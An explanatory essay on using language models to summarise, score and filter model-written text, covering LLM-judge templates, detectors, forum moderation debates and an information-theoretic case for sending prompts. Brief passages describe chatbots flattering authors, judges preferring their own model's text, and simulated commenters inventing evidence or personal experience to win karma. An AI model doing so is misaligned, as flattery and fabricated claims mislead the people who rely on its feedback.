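# Using language models to read, summarise and judge text written by language models

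## When one model writes and another reads

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. The same model can write an email, summarise it, answer questions about it or grade it, and people now use such models both to write a message and to read it. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the cartoonist Tom Fishburne drew two people at computers in *AI Written, AI Read*. A man explains that AI turns his single bullet point into a long email he can pretend he wrote. A woman explains that AI turns the long email into a single bullet point, so she can pretend she read the email.

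Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the same round trip, in which the sender's model expands a short message and the receiver's model shortens it again. He called it "very strange" in a tweet reproduced in the blog post *Sam Altman's Tweet and the Future of Chat*. In the *Sam Altman* episode of the podcast How I Write, he blamed the habit on people's failure to agree that they "just want the bullet points back and forth".

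The linguist Victor Mair reposted the cartoon on the blog Language Log in *AI Written, AI Read* (2025), where a commenter named Andrew Usher explained why the joke is hard to dismiss. Each person makes a sensible choice. The sender saves typing and looks courteous, the recipient saves reading, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. Each seems more productive, but the message ends up about as long as it began, after two machines have worked on it. Whether the exchange is irrational depends on whether the expansion added anything the recipient wanted, which the cartoon leaves out.

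### Why length stopped being evidence of effort

Until recently, writing a text nearly always took longer than reading it. In *It's rude to show AI output to people*, the software engineer Alex Martsinovich writes that readers could be sure a human had at least spent time writing a text, which Martsinovich calls proof of thought. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful 600-word letter takes an hour to write and three minutes to read. The author spends twenty times as long on it as the reader. If the author instead types a one-line prompt (the instruction and material that a person gives a model) in twenty seconds and sends the result unread, the reader spends nine times as long as the author. If the letter goes to fifty people, they spend two and a half hours in total reading it.

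Institutions have long treated length as evidence of effort, though it was always weak evidence. People could use form letters or ghostwriters, and a week's work could still produce a useless memo. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2024) gives the example of letters of recommendation in *AI's ability to write for us*. A good one takes time because the professor has to understand the student and fit the letter to the job, and spending that time signals support for the application. A model can now produce a letter that Mollick judges better than most of those he receives. He still writes his own by hand, and wonders whether this hurts his students. His earlier essay, *Setting time on fire and the temptation of The Button*, extends the worry to performance reviews, grant applications and other documents whose readers treat the amount and quality of writing as a measure of thought.

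Polish, like length, has lost value as evidence. Johan Fourie argues in a working paper that fluency becomes a less reliable signal of quality once fluent prose is easy to produce. With some texts, the recipient mostly wanted the writer's effort. Fishburne recalls that administrators at Vanderbilt University had to apologise in February 2023 for a message consoling students after a shooting at another university, because they had left in a footnote crediting ChatGPT. One response is to require the effort that writing used to take. The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, proposes that a forum comment should never take its author much less effort than it takes its readers. Another response is to make reading easier as well, for which the recipient also needs a model.

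### The jobs of an AI reader

Both halves of the cartoon now come in one product. In January 2026 Google built its Gemini 3 model further into Gmail, an email service with more than 3 billion users, as Munis (2026) reported in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*. The company's announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, describes a tool that drafts emails from scratch, and tools for recipients that condense long threads, answer questions about the inbox and pick out important messages.

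An AI reader, meaning a model that reads another model's text, can therefore do different jobs, and a person who relies on it risks a different kind of mistake with each.

*Summarising* replaces a long text with a short one. The usual test is faithfulness, meaning that the original supports everything in the summary. A faithful summary can still omit something the reader needs. For example, a model might condense a lease accurately but leave out the one clause about penalties. The reader can check the lease herself, but she asked for a summary to avoid reading it.

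*Answering questions* lets the human choose the subject. Google's example is a user who asks which plumber quoted for a bathroom renovation the year before. The model doesn't have to predict what the user cares about, which removes one source of error. But people ask only about things they suspect are there, so they won't see a warning they didn't think to ask about.

*Scoring* gives the human a number, a grade or a ranking. Under Mair's post, another commenter, Ross Presser, recalled an episode of the television comedy *South Park* in which children hand in essays written by ChatGPT and their teacher has ChatGPT grade them. The teacher gets marks without learning what the essays contain.

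*Deciding what a human sees* goes further, since the human may never learn that a text existed. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes handing this job to assistants from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report on his inbox each morning, and one keeps a running checklist of the emails he needs to answer. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he grew comfortable with giving up control, and he now tells people waiting for a reply to blame his agent. Someone who reads a bad summary may notice that it is odd, but has no sign that the agent wrongly passed over a message until somebody complains.

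One tool may do several of these jobs in a row. An inbox assistant can score every message, drop those below a cut-off and summarise the rest. A message wrongly scored below the cut-off cannot appear in the summary.

People also differ in how much of their reading and writing they hand over to AI. Siegler lets agents sort his email but rejects every reply they draft, because he wants to know what he is telling people in his own name. Birchall (2026), in *Hachette's CEO says AI shortcuts are creating a 'worse C-suite'*, describes executives who save hours by letting AI summarise articles and write their emails. David Shelley, the chief executive of the publisher Hachette, writes all his own emails.

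### How an LLM judge works

Scoring needs a closer look, because the mechanism is simple and the name suggests something grander. An LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model) is an ordinary language model whose prompt asks for a verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text to be judged and C is the context, usually a fixed template containing the instructions and criteria. The sign ⊕ means that a program joins the two, for instance by pasting the text below the instructions. P is the language model, which continues the joined text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. E is the resulting evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The formula doesn't guarantee that the evaluation is correct. Gu and colleagues give a second formula for a *reliable*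 evaluation, which adds checks for bias, consistency and resistance to manipulation.

Suppose a housing association wants to sort tenants' repair requests. It writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached: two for saying where the fault is, two for describing it, and one for giving a time when somebody will be home. A tenant writes, "The kitchen tap in flat 9 has dripped since Sunday and the cupboard under it is wet." A program pastes the rubric and the request into a prompt template. The model writes that the request gives the location (two points) and describes the fault (two points) but names no time for a visit (none), and ends with a total of four out of five. The program copies the four into a table and goes on to the next request.

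Small choices in the prompt template matter. The sample scoring prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the model to reason step by step before giving a whole-number score from 1 to 10. This order lets the score depend on the reasoning, because the model builds on the text already there. Reasoning written after the score could only justify it. The prompt covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity in general terms, so the model has to decide what a 6 means. A rubric leaves less for the model to decide. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes grading with a rubric from rating general quality, because a judge with a rubric assigns points under defined criteria and levels. Where a correct answer exists, the template can also include it, so that the model can compare the text with the answer instead of working the answer out.

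In the other main form, the judge chooses between two texts. Say a second tenant has the same leak and writes, "I wish to raise, with respect, an ongoing concern about the plumbing provision in my home, which has caused considerable distress to the whole household." The template contains the first request as A, the second as B, and a question about which gives the repair team more to act on. The model answers "A". It assigns no points, and it would also answer "A" if both requests were poor and A was only the better of the two.

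A model judging two texts may favour whichever comes first. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore have the model judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A text wins only if the model picks it both times. If the verdict changes with the order, they record a tie.

Both comparison and scoring have drawbacks, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Comparing every pair of n texts means judging n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred repair requests need 4,950 calls to the model, or 9,900 if each pair is also judged in reverse order, while scoring them needs only a hundred. But scores can miss a fine difference between two texts, and they may shift when someone replaces the judge with another model. The choice usually depends on the purpose. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), developers who collect preferences to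 train models mostly rely on comparison, while a teacher marking against a rubric needs a score that means something by itself.

Gu and colleagues also describe yes-or-no judgements, and one of their templates has the model judge whether an article supports a given sentence. One model can check whether another model's summary is faithful to the article by making that judgement for each sentence of the summary.

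### Judging a text and detecting its author

None of these jobs requires the model to work out who wrote the text. That is the task of an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote a text but doesn't assess its quality. People often confuse detecting authorship with judging quality, perhaps because so much careless text now comes from models, but the two tasks use different information and can produce opposite answers about the same page.

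*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, uses a pure judge. It receives the task, a reference solution and the solution to be graded, and it is "blind to solution origin", so it would treat the same solution equally whether a student or a model handed it in. A detector, by contrast, rated *A screed against AI slop*, a blog post from the publishing-technology company Silverchair, 100% AI-generated. Its author had written an angry email, polished it with Anthropic's model Claude, then worked with Claude again to turn it into a post and cut the draft by a third. One can argue about whether the figure is right for a text with that history, but either way it doesn't show whether the post is worth reading.

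The tool an institution needs depends on what it wants to keep out. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* reopened to submissions once it believed it could separate human stories from AI ones, though Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, doubt that anyone knows how long the method will last. An editor who wants human authors needs to exclude a model's story even if it is superb. A housing association that has a leak to fix doesn't need to know whether a person or a model wrote the report of it.

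A user of the Effective Altruism Forum takes a middle position in *midtermist12's quick takes*. If sounding AI-written strongly predicts that a piece is bad, a reader may reasonably stop as soon as they notice it. But a reader who decides to read and evaluate the piece should not then mark it down for its origin. Detection and evaluation can be hard to separate in practice, because a judge that is never told who wrote a text may still show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own model's text higher than the quality warrants.

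### What people disagree about

The dispute is over what a recipient should do with model-written text, and what a sender owes in the first place. One position is to let AI read it: people have more to read than time to read it in, a model can find the useful part, and a text deserves judgment on its contents whoever or whatever wrote it. Others would have the sender skip the expansion and send the prompt. Panickssery, in *Just Posting Some Prompts*, quotes the writer Byrne Hobart, who asks people to share the prompt so that ChatGPT can write the essay for him with his own interests in view. The remaining position is that someone must stand behind a text. TsviBT, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that readers want contact with the mind that produced the words, and want testimony, a statement that an identifiable person vouches for and can answer questions about. A flawless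 summary would not meet that objection, since it would still be a summary of something nobody had said. Much of the rest of the quarrel, however, turns on matters of fact:

- How much of a text survives when a model summarises it, and does the summary bring in anything false? If a summary reliably returned the sender's point, padding would do little harm to people who have AI readers.
- Do LLM judges rate model-written text fairly, or can a writer gain marks by having a model rephrase work that is otherwise unchanged?
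- What does the round trip cost in computing and in human attention, compared with sending the short message?
- Do readers trust a text, or its sender, less once they learn that a model wrote it, and do rules about disclosure help?

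## The case for letting AI read AI-written text

Spelled out in full, the argument for letting AI read AI-written text needs four premises:

1. What a reader wants from a text is its content, meaning the facts, arguments and proposals in it.
2. A model can assess content well enough to separate texts that deserve a person's time from those that don't.
3. A model reads far more cheaply than a person does.
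4. Once a reader, human or AI, has assessed the content, knowing who or what wrote it adds nothing.

If all four hold, people should filter text by quality and ignore its origin. In practice, people make parts of this argument separately, mostly when objecting to forum rules that single out AI text.

### Whether origin matters after reading

The Effective Altruism Forum user midtermist12 came to argue for AI readers after being frustrated by the response to a post written with AI help. The post drew plenty of comments, but the most upvoted ones were about detecting the AI and had little to do with the post's ideas. midtermist12 had used the model to develop, structure and draft the post's argument, deciding at each step what to keep, and with a full-time job would otherwise have posted nothing. midtermist12 complained that readers demanded a thoroughness they don't ask of equally provocative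 posts that don't sound AI-written.

The premise that content is what matters is easy to accept for a repair manual, because if the instructions fix the boiler, the owner has what she wanted. The premise is much harder to accept for a message of condolence, and an opinion piece falls somewhere in between.

Another forum user went after the fourth premise with two comparisons. An essay set in Comic Sans, a font that serious writers avoid, may look unpromising, but someone who has read the essay carefully should forget about the font. A psychology paper by a known data fraudster is different. Even after a careful reading, the reader should trust it less than the same paper from somebody else, because reading doesn't reveal invented data. In the language of causal statistics, reading "screens off" the font but not the fraudster. For AI authorship to be like the font, this would have to be true:

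P(sound | assessment, origin) = P(sound | assessment)

In words, once the reader knows what the assessment found, learning where the text came from does not change the probability that the text is sound.

Whether it still matters who wrote a post that has passed a reader's check depends on how many unsound posts the check lets through. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the human-written posts on a forum are sound, but only a tenth of the AI-written ones are, and that the check passes 90% of sound posts and 30% of unsound ones. Of every 100 human posts, 45 sound and 15 unsound ones pass, so a human post that passes is sound 75% of the time. Of every 100 AI posts, 9 sound and 27 unsound ones pass, so an AI post that passes is sound only 25% of the time, and origin still matters a great deal. If a better check passes the same share of sound posts but only 1% of unsound ones, those chances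 rise to 99% and 91%, and a busy reader could reasonably ignore who wrote each post.

The fourth premise therefore depends on the second, because knowing a text's origin adds less when the assessment is better. The fourth premise is also harder to satisfy if AI text is better at passing the check. A third user thought it was, because AI adds polish without improving the ideas. If polish lets half of the unsound AI posts through the weaker check, only 17% of the AI posts that pass are sound.

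midtermist12 conceded that the fraudster comparison was the best objection so far, but still called it prejudice to mark down a text for its origin. Police may consult crime statistics when they choose whom to investigate, the argument ran, while a judge may not lower the standard of proof for the same reason. The third user answered that courts protect defendants because a wrongful conviction is terrible, whereas wrongly ignoring a decent post costs little, and anyone can open a new account and post more. That answer seems right for a single reader with a long queue. It is weaker for a moderator, who can keep a post from everyone.

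### The LessWrong dispute over filtering by content

The most detailed argument about filtering took place in early 2026 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Its moderators were already receiving many AI-written submissions. Raemon reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent, recursive process they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed an average closer to 8 a day, up from less than 1. One reader asked several chatbots where to publish such a piece, and all of them recommended LessWrong.

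Eight months later these posts had become rarer, and some had been replaced by posts that were harder to judge. A typical author now described months of machine-learning experiments done with ChatGPT, using the right vocabulary but not explaining why the results should interest anyone. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of these posts was legitimate.

The moderators planned an editor in which authors would put AI text into marked blocks, a feature they later announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. One commenter, concerned about research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), objected that the site should look for bad content instead of AI content. Suppose an expert spends months guiding Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through a good piece of alignment research. A moderator confirmed that the write-up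 would still need the AI label. Its author would then have to do good research and also persuade people to read it although it carries the same label as careless work. The commenter thought doing good research should be enough. Persuading readers takes different skills, and the people best at the research may not be those the forum already knows and trusts.

The commenter offered several alternatives:

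- *A karma fee.* Karma is the score that users earn from other people's votes. An author could pay some of it to have a post kept apart from the careless ones. Only someone who expected the post to do well would find the fee worth paying.
- *A trust account.* Users with at least 100 karma would get credit for responsible AI use, and would overdraw it if they repeatedly posted rubbish.
- *Tolerance for some weak posts.* The site could accept that up to 10% of posts came from AI, because of what moderators and readers would learn from them.
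- *A retuned detector.* The site would label posts with its own detector instead of relying on authors' honesty, and adjust the detector over time to look for bad work.

The first two rely on the author having something to lose rather than on a judgment about the text. They would probably work better for established users than for newcomers, who have no karma to lose and send most of the posts that trouble the moderators.

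The moderator mainly replied by pointing to the public list of rejected posts and asking whether the site would be better if such material appeared unmarked. The commenter searched the list and found about 12 cases in six months in which a person had rejected a post for AI writing, compared with 507 posts accepted in February alone. As the commenter acknowledged, software had made the vast majority of the rejections. The 12 are the cases left after the detector had run, so their small number doesn't show how many bad posts would appear without it.

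The moderator also argued that models could not yet do alignment research cheaply without an expert to verify the result and write it up, or at least vouch for it. Once they could, the moderator expected the results to come from AI companies first, and the forum would have to rethink far more than its posting rules. The commenter replied that new abilities spread unevenly, and that academics outside the companies were already automating papers. The moderator's argument was based on the models of early 2026, and it gets weaker as models improve.

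In a separate discussion, a moderator told a user who wanted to post AI-drafted prose how much work filtering by content would be for the staff. About a dozen obviously AI-written posts arrived each day. Skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes, while judging the ideas in each would take hours. This is a good argument against having people filter by content, but it doesn't apply to the proposal that a model should do the judging, which is where AI reading would save the most time.

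A user called Dagon, replying to Raemon, argued that whether AI wrote a post is a separate question from whether the post is good. Dagon said the site needs an indicator of quality for posts that haven't had many votes yet, so it would eventually have to grade posts with AI. Another participant suggested a model that predicts how much karma a post will have after two weeks. The site could use the prediction to decide how prominently to show the post in its first six hours, then gradually switch to real votes. A critic pointed out that people vote on what they see, so the prediction would partly cause the result it was meant to forecast.

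Wanting to be more concise, Dagon then gave the comment's points to Claude Opus 4.6 and posted its version below the original as what the comment should have been, saying it took about a tenth of the effort. Raemon found the AI version nearly empty. For example, it recommended "reputation systems" when the whole problem was how to build one. Another reader's attention drifted. Dagon reread the passage carefully, agreed, and reversed position, accepting substantial AI authorship as a proxy for low quality for now, though probably not for long. One comment is weak evidence, but Dagon knew exactly what the text should say and still approved a poor version after a quick look. A careful reading exposed the fault without a detector.

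Newer members made the argument more gently. Richard, in *A letter to the Editor*, accepted that moderators should remove blatantly AI-generated posts but asked for "quality control, not a purity test" when a piece was informative. Somebody replied that the policy was already mostly about quality in practice. The Effective Altruism Forum has since moved towards one of the commenter's suggestions. In July 2026 it said it would try labelling posts by their detector score, which still indicates authorship rather than quality, after authors had disclosed AI use both too much and too little (EA Forum, 2026).

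A comment under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* challenges the argument's first premise. Even if AI posts were as good as human ones, most readers could generate similar text themselves, with prompts suited to what they want to know, while human writing is comparatively scarce. A text with good content can therefore still add little to what its reader could already get. A defender can fairly answer that a quality filter should count novelty as part of quality, but judging novelty is much harder for the AI reader than spotting errors.

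### What readers and writers stand to gain

AI summaries appeal to readers partly because they help them keep up. Lesley Fearn, a teacher and affiliate researcher writing in the Open University's *Carry on Reading*, sets out the case for academics who must fit reading around teaching, administration and caring for others. Scholars have always skimmed, and an AI summary makes this faster and helps them decide which texts to read in full. Fearn contrasts this with the view of Sophie Scott, who argued on a BBC podcast that people create new ideas by struggling with difficult texts, and even by misreading them. A summary removes that struggle, which matters most for novels and demanding scholarship, and much less for a two-line request that a model has stretched to a page.

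An AI reader can also adapt one text to different people's needs. Suppose a council publishes an eighty-page transport plan drafted by a model. A cyclist wants to know what will happen to one junction, and a shopkeeper wants to know when lorries may unload. No single summary would serve both, but each can ask a model about the part that concerns them and then ask a follow-up question.

Raemon, who has little mathematical background, tried something similar with a technical post on LessWrong, asking the site's built-in model what the notation meant. Its answer was that a curly F stood for a class of functions and that f ∈ F meant f was one of them. Raemon was considering a feature that would show such explanations when a reader hovers over a symbol. A person wrote that post, but the explanations would help just as much with one written by a model.

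According to midtermist12, readers who treat AI style as a fault disadvantage experts who need help structuring an argument, non-native English speakers, and parents with thirty minutes to spare. A LessWrong user who wanted looser rules on AI writing argued that moderators must either exempt non-native speakers, which makes the rules look arbitrary, or make writing harder for them.

Another LessWrong user extended the argument to people with dyslexia, limited working memory or trouble with planning, and added that a model also helps them read by translating long posts into a form they can use. A respondent with ADHD disagreed about the help with writing, saying that models had returned only the ideas already in the prompt, without the connections between them, so anyone able to write a sufficient prompt hardly needed the help. Both were reporting their own experience and both may be right,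 since putting an existing draft into fluent English is a smaller task than working out what somebody means.

A staff member who was drafting the forum's AI rules replied to midtermist12 that a good post with valuable ideas is equally good whoever or whatever wrote it. But the staff member stops reading when a text is clearly AI-generated, because most such text is poor or too long, and thought many AI-written posts would be better as the bullet points their authors started with. Later, midtermist12 partly agreed, saying that authors have less reason to hold back bad work now that writing takes so little time.

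### Simulated readers before publication

People can also use AI readers on text they plan to send, before anyone else spends time on it. In *Virtual Comments*, Gwern proposes that LessWrong authors get comments on their drafts from simulated versions of the forum's regulars. Gwern would still require a human to improve AI output before posting it, unless the author presents it as a sample.

The proposal starts from a weakness of ordinary chatbots. Asked to criticise an essay, they tend to flatter the author or make obvious points. A model that imitates a particular, opinionated person might do better, and LessWrong's regulars have written enough for models to know them well. The system would work roughly like this:

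1. Developers train a model further on the site's posts and comments, together with who wrote each one and how much karma it earned. If that isn't feasible, they put the archive into the prompt and store the model's processed version of it, so that the model doesn't have to read it again each time.
2. The system adds the author's own past writing and the new draft.
3. The model writes comments in the manner of, say, Gwern or the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then the replies those comments might attract. It can also produce separate sets for typos, confusing passages, related work and criticism.
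4. After each comment the model predicts its karma, and the system discards those with low predictions.
5. The author revises the draft, and the comments disappear when the post goes up. An author who wants to keep one can quote it, and takes responsibility for it.

If even a model can predict an objection, the author may as well deal with it before publishing. Gwern would rather waste some computation than the author's time, so the system should show few or no comments when it has nothing useful to offer.

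Asking a model for high-karma LessWrong comments leads it to invent evidence or personal experience, because the best comments there often cite them. In Gwern's example, the simulated Gwern responds to a new idea by claiming to have tried it more than a hundred times without success. That would be a valuable comment if it came from the real Gwern. Gwern suggests generating comments at many different karma levels and choosing among them, but has no firm solution.

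This fault is a nuisance for an author, who knows her subject and can ignore an implausible claim. It would do more damage in a filter. A model that ranks posts by predicted karma could also reward the appearance of evidence, and readers relying on it would never see the better posts it ranked lower.

### Which premises are empirical

Researchers can test how well models sort text by comparing their choices with those of experts and checking whether polish or AI authorship changes the result. The level of accuracy required is a choice, because it depends on how much worse it is to miss a valuable text than to read a useless one. Researchers can also test whether using models lowers costs, provided they include the cost of checking the model's work and fixing its mistakes.

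The claim that a text's origin tells you nothing more once the text has been assessed is also a factual one, although people usually argue about it in terms of fairness. A forum could test it by having experts examine posts that its AI reader had passed, without knowing who wrote them, and comparing how often the AI-written and human-written ones failed. The result would hold only for that AI reader and the writing models of the time. Even if the AI-written posts failed more often, midtermist12 would still call it unjust to mark one down for its origin, and the test could not settle whether it is.

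The premise that content is what readers want is mostly a value judgment. Surveys can record what people say they want from a letter or an essay, but they can't show that someone who wants a person to have written it is wrong.

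## The case for sending the prompt instead

Even someone who thinks only a text's content matters may see no point in having one model read what another has written. If the prompt already contained everything the sender had to say, the recipient's model only removes what the sender's model added. The sender could avoid both steps by sending the prompt.

*LLM Inflation* (Tratt, 2025) gives an office example of the round trip. Bob needs a new computer and has to submit a four-paragraph business case. He uses a model to write it, and his manager uses a model to reduce it to one sentence. Tratt is amused that this reverses what computers normally do, which is to compress data before sending it and expand it afterwards. He doesn't blame the models, but thinks people are at best rewarding obfuscation and at worst letting it hide unclear thinking. Bob could have sent one sentence only if his employer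 was willing to accept it, so the advice to send the prompt is partly advice to recipients.

### What readers could do with the prompt

Gwern's proposed policy for LessWrong rests partly on the point that readers can prompt a model themselves. If somebody pastes another user's comment into ChatGPT and posts the reply after a quick skim, Gwern tells them that "I am just as capable as you are" of doing the same in another browser tab. The prompt was little more than the comment itself, so the poster has contributed nothing the other user lacked. The software developer Simon Willison makes the same complaint in *Anti-patterns* about programmers who ask colleagues to review AI-written code that nobody has checked. Those colleagues, he writes, "could have prompted an agent themselves".

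The blogger Jacob Falkovich, in a remark that Panickssery quotes, grants that a model writes well enough once a more careful sender has told it exactly what to say, to whom, how to structure the argument and why they are making it. But by then the sender has already said it in the prompt, and Falkovich sees no reason why Claude should be "the only one who hears what you wanted to say".

Byrne Hobart wanted the prompt so that his own model could tailor the essay to him. In *Prompt around and find out*, Snyder describes trying this with ideas from a friend, Sam Schillace. Schillace sent a plain text file instead of a finished document, and Snyder had AI "rehydrate" it to the level of detail she wanted, including a six-page version. One drawback is that each reader gets a different text, so two people discussing Schillace's ideas may each rely on a paragraph the other never saw.

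Alejandro Revilla wants something similar for code. He has maintained jPOS, software that large companies use to handle billions of dollars a day, for a quarter of a century. Outsiders propose changes to such a project in pull requests, which a maintainer has to review before accepting. In Revilla (2026), *From Pull Requests to Prompt Requests*, he predicts that AI-written ones will soon arrive in the hundreds. To review one, he has to work out what the contributor wanted, guess the prompt and check the reasoning after the fact. He puts this at about ten times the difficulty of exploring the same idea with his own AI. He would rather receive a "prompt request" that contains:

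- the problem the contributor wants to solve
- its context within jPOS
- the risks and side effects the contributor expects
- the prompt, whether already used or only proposed
- the expected outcome, including tests

Revilla can then refine the prompt, try it on several models, or decide against the change before reading any code. The tenfold figure is his impression, but he has a good reason to run the prompt himself. He knows the project's plans, security obligations and past bugs, and a stranger's model probably lacks that context. When the recipient has more relevant context than the sender, the recipient's model is likely to produce a better result.

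Other critics of AI text would rather have a short message in the sender's own words than the prompt. *Don't be a meat proxy* (Willison, 2026) takes its title from Niklas Gruhn's name for people who paste AI output to their colleagues. Willison doesn't mind them consulting a model, but asks them to read and check its answer and then write their own. The programmer in PRGRMMR's *A Prompt Is Not a Thought* gets at least five requests a week to review documents, most of them wordy and apparently unread by their senders. When writing, this programmer drafts by hand, shortens the draft on review, and only then asks an AI for an opinion. In The Diff's *Using AI for Writing like a Responsible Adult*, Hobart recommends asking models for reading lists and for comments on a draft, then typing in the changes yourself. He thinks publishing generated text implies that writing it wasn't worth the effort,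 and that publishing it is fine for some marketing copy but mostly pointless elsewhere.

### Eleven published prompts

Panickssery noticed that people kept asking for prompts but nobody seemed to post any, so he published a list of eleven of his own, with short descriptions and links to the research reports that Claude had produced from them. But even people who are willing to share their prompts may no longer have them. Panickssery could recover only five of the eleven, and for the other six he gave the "research spec" that Claude had written from what he typed.

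Readers also learn more from some of the prompts than from others. In one, Panickssery asks for a comparison of criminal procedure in eleven Western countries, with tables and court cases. A reader who receives only that prompt learns which questions interested Panickssery, but would have to repeat the research to learn anything about the law in Denmark.

One of the specs, by contrast, is for a paper titled "The Prisoner's Dilemma is Good", and it includes the thesis that the paper must defend. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, though both would do better by cooperating.) The spec shows that the conclusion came before the research, which might not be apparent from the finished paper. One reader asked whether Claude would have argued the opposite just as convincingly. Another thought that a good prompt either leaves the conclusion open or sets out the whole argument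 in tedious detail, and that anything in between produces an automated advocate. Even if the paper is excellent, someone deciding how far to trust it would benefit from seeing the spec.

When a text grows out of a long exchange with a model, no single prompt produced it, but the author can publish the exchange. *Windows Of The Mind* (Epstein, 2026) traces this practice among writers back to Vauhini Vara's "Ghosts" of 2021. Vara had been unable to write about her sister's death and tried doing so with OpenAI's GPT-3. She printed her own words in bold and the model's in a typewriter font, so readers could see who wrote what and how her own passages got longer as the piece went on.

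### The data processing inequality

The claim that the round trip adds nothing has a mathematical form. Let M be what the sender means, P the prompt, T the text that the sender's model writes, and S the summary that the recipient's model makes of it. Suppose that meaning affects the prompt, that only the prompt carries it into the text, and that only the text carries it into the summary:

M → P → T → S

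It follows that

I(M;S) ≤ I(M;T) ≤ I(M;P)

I(M;S) is the *mutual information* between M and S, which is how much, on average, learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. As Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else, a result known as the data processing inequality. The sender's model may correctly guess something the sender meant but left out, but the recipient cannot tell that guess from a wrong one.

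A building manager has to tell tenants when and where the water will be off. It could be Tuesday or Wednesday, morning or afternoon, and in the east or west wing. If the tenants consider all eight combinations equally likely, the message has three bits to convey. The manager's prompt, "water off Tues morning, east wing", conveys all three. A model turns this into a 300-word email with added phrases about valued residents and essential maintenance. If the email keeps the three facts, it still conveys only three bits, because the extra words add no information about the outage.

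A tenant's model then summarises the email. If it always gets the day and time right but names the wrong wing in one case out of ten, the summary carries about 2.5 bits. The information about the wing drops from 1 bit to 0.53, because a tenant who knows the error rate can't be sure the wing is right. If the email had left out the wing, no summary of it could carry more than 2 bits. If the manager had forgotten to type the wing in the first place, neither model could have recovered it.

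The inequality rules out a gain but doesn't predict a loss. If the email and the summary both preserve the three facts, it holds with equality throughout. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues found in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* that distortion can build up along a chain of models in practice, but this has to be measured. The calculation also favours the round trip by assuming that the tenant knows how reliable the summary is. A tenant who believes a wrong summary, and fills the bath in the wrong wing, may be worse off than one who received no message.

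### What a text can contain that the prompt did not

The argument is sound, but it applies only to M, the sender's meaning, and not to the state of the world. Panickssery wanted a comparison of eleven legal systems, and the model could look up laws that he had never read. Those laws reached the report without passing through his prompt, so the report can contain far more information about them than the prompt did. A reader with the same model and sources could repeat the search, but if fifty readers want the comparison, it makes little sense to send them all the prompt.

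Long calculations raise a different problem, because Shannon's information theory, from which the inequality comes, ignores the effort of working something out. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so on Shannon's measure the encrypted and decrypted versions are equally informative. Nobody who has to read the message would agree. They therefore define a measure that depends on the reader:

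I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of prediction methods the reader can use. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the reader uses the best of those methods without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is what remains after seeing X. For a reader who can't break the code, an encrypted X gives almost no information about Y, and decrypting X increases that information. Processing can thus create usable information, so this measure does not obey the data processing inequality.

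The same reasoning can justify expanding a message. Suppose an engineer writes "p99 up after deploy, rolled back", meaning that the slowest requests to a website got slower after an update, which the engineer then undid. A customer may not understand the note. A model's three-sentence explanation adds nothing to what the engineer meant, but the customer can use it. Sending only the note would be enough if the customer has her own model and thinks to ask it for an explanation.

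A reader would find it hard to repeat hours of computation from the prompt alone. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength without any human data. It started from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both of which can be described briefly. By a traditional measure, the trained program would contain almost no new information, which they consider clearly wrong. They make the same point about mathematicians who derive new results from axioms. If a model has spent a night searching for a proof, the sender should send the proof. A reader who got only the prompt would have to run the search for another night, and it might fail.

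Private context is harder still to recreate. A sender might type "answer Priya about the invoice" into an assistant that can read his mailbox, and the assistant might reply that the payment went out on the 3rd and give the reference number. Priya would learn nothing from running the same prompt on the same model, because her assistant can't see his mail. The inequality holds if P includes everything the model read, but then sending the prompt means sending the mailbox. One programmer, who builds texts from large amounts of material over many prompts, remarked that a reader might as well ask for the browser history too. The sensible short message to Priya is the payment date and reference number, neither of which was in the typed prompt.

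The sender may also have chosen among drafts. If she generates k of them and picks the one closest to what she means, her meaning reaches the text through her choice as well as through the prompt, and the limit becomes

I(M;T) ≤ I(M;P) + log₂ k

Picking one draft out of twenty can add at most 4.3 bits of information, but more complex choices can add more. Suppose a colleague types in three ideas, the model expands them to twenty and she keeps ten. There are 184,756 ways to choose those ten, so her selection can carry up to 17.5 bits about what she thinks. A reader with the same model can generate twenty ideas but can't recover her judgment of them. These are small numbers compared with the length of a report, but the number of bits doesn't measure their value, since one bit is enough to identify which of two proofs is correct.

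Gwern's policy doesn't simply demand prompts, because a person can make a model's output worth posting by adding something that the prompt didn't contain. Gwern's examples include filtering, fact-checking, commentary, curation and comparing the answers of several models. Gwern also asks anyone who posts a model's answer to confirm first that its references exist and support its claims. Readers could check the references themselves, but if the author does it, they don't each have to repeat the work.

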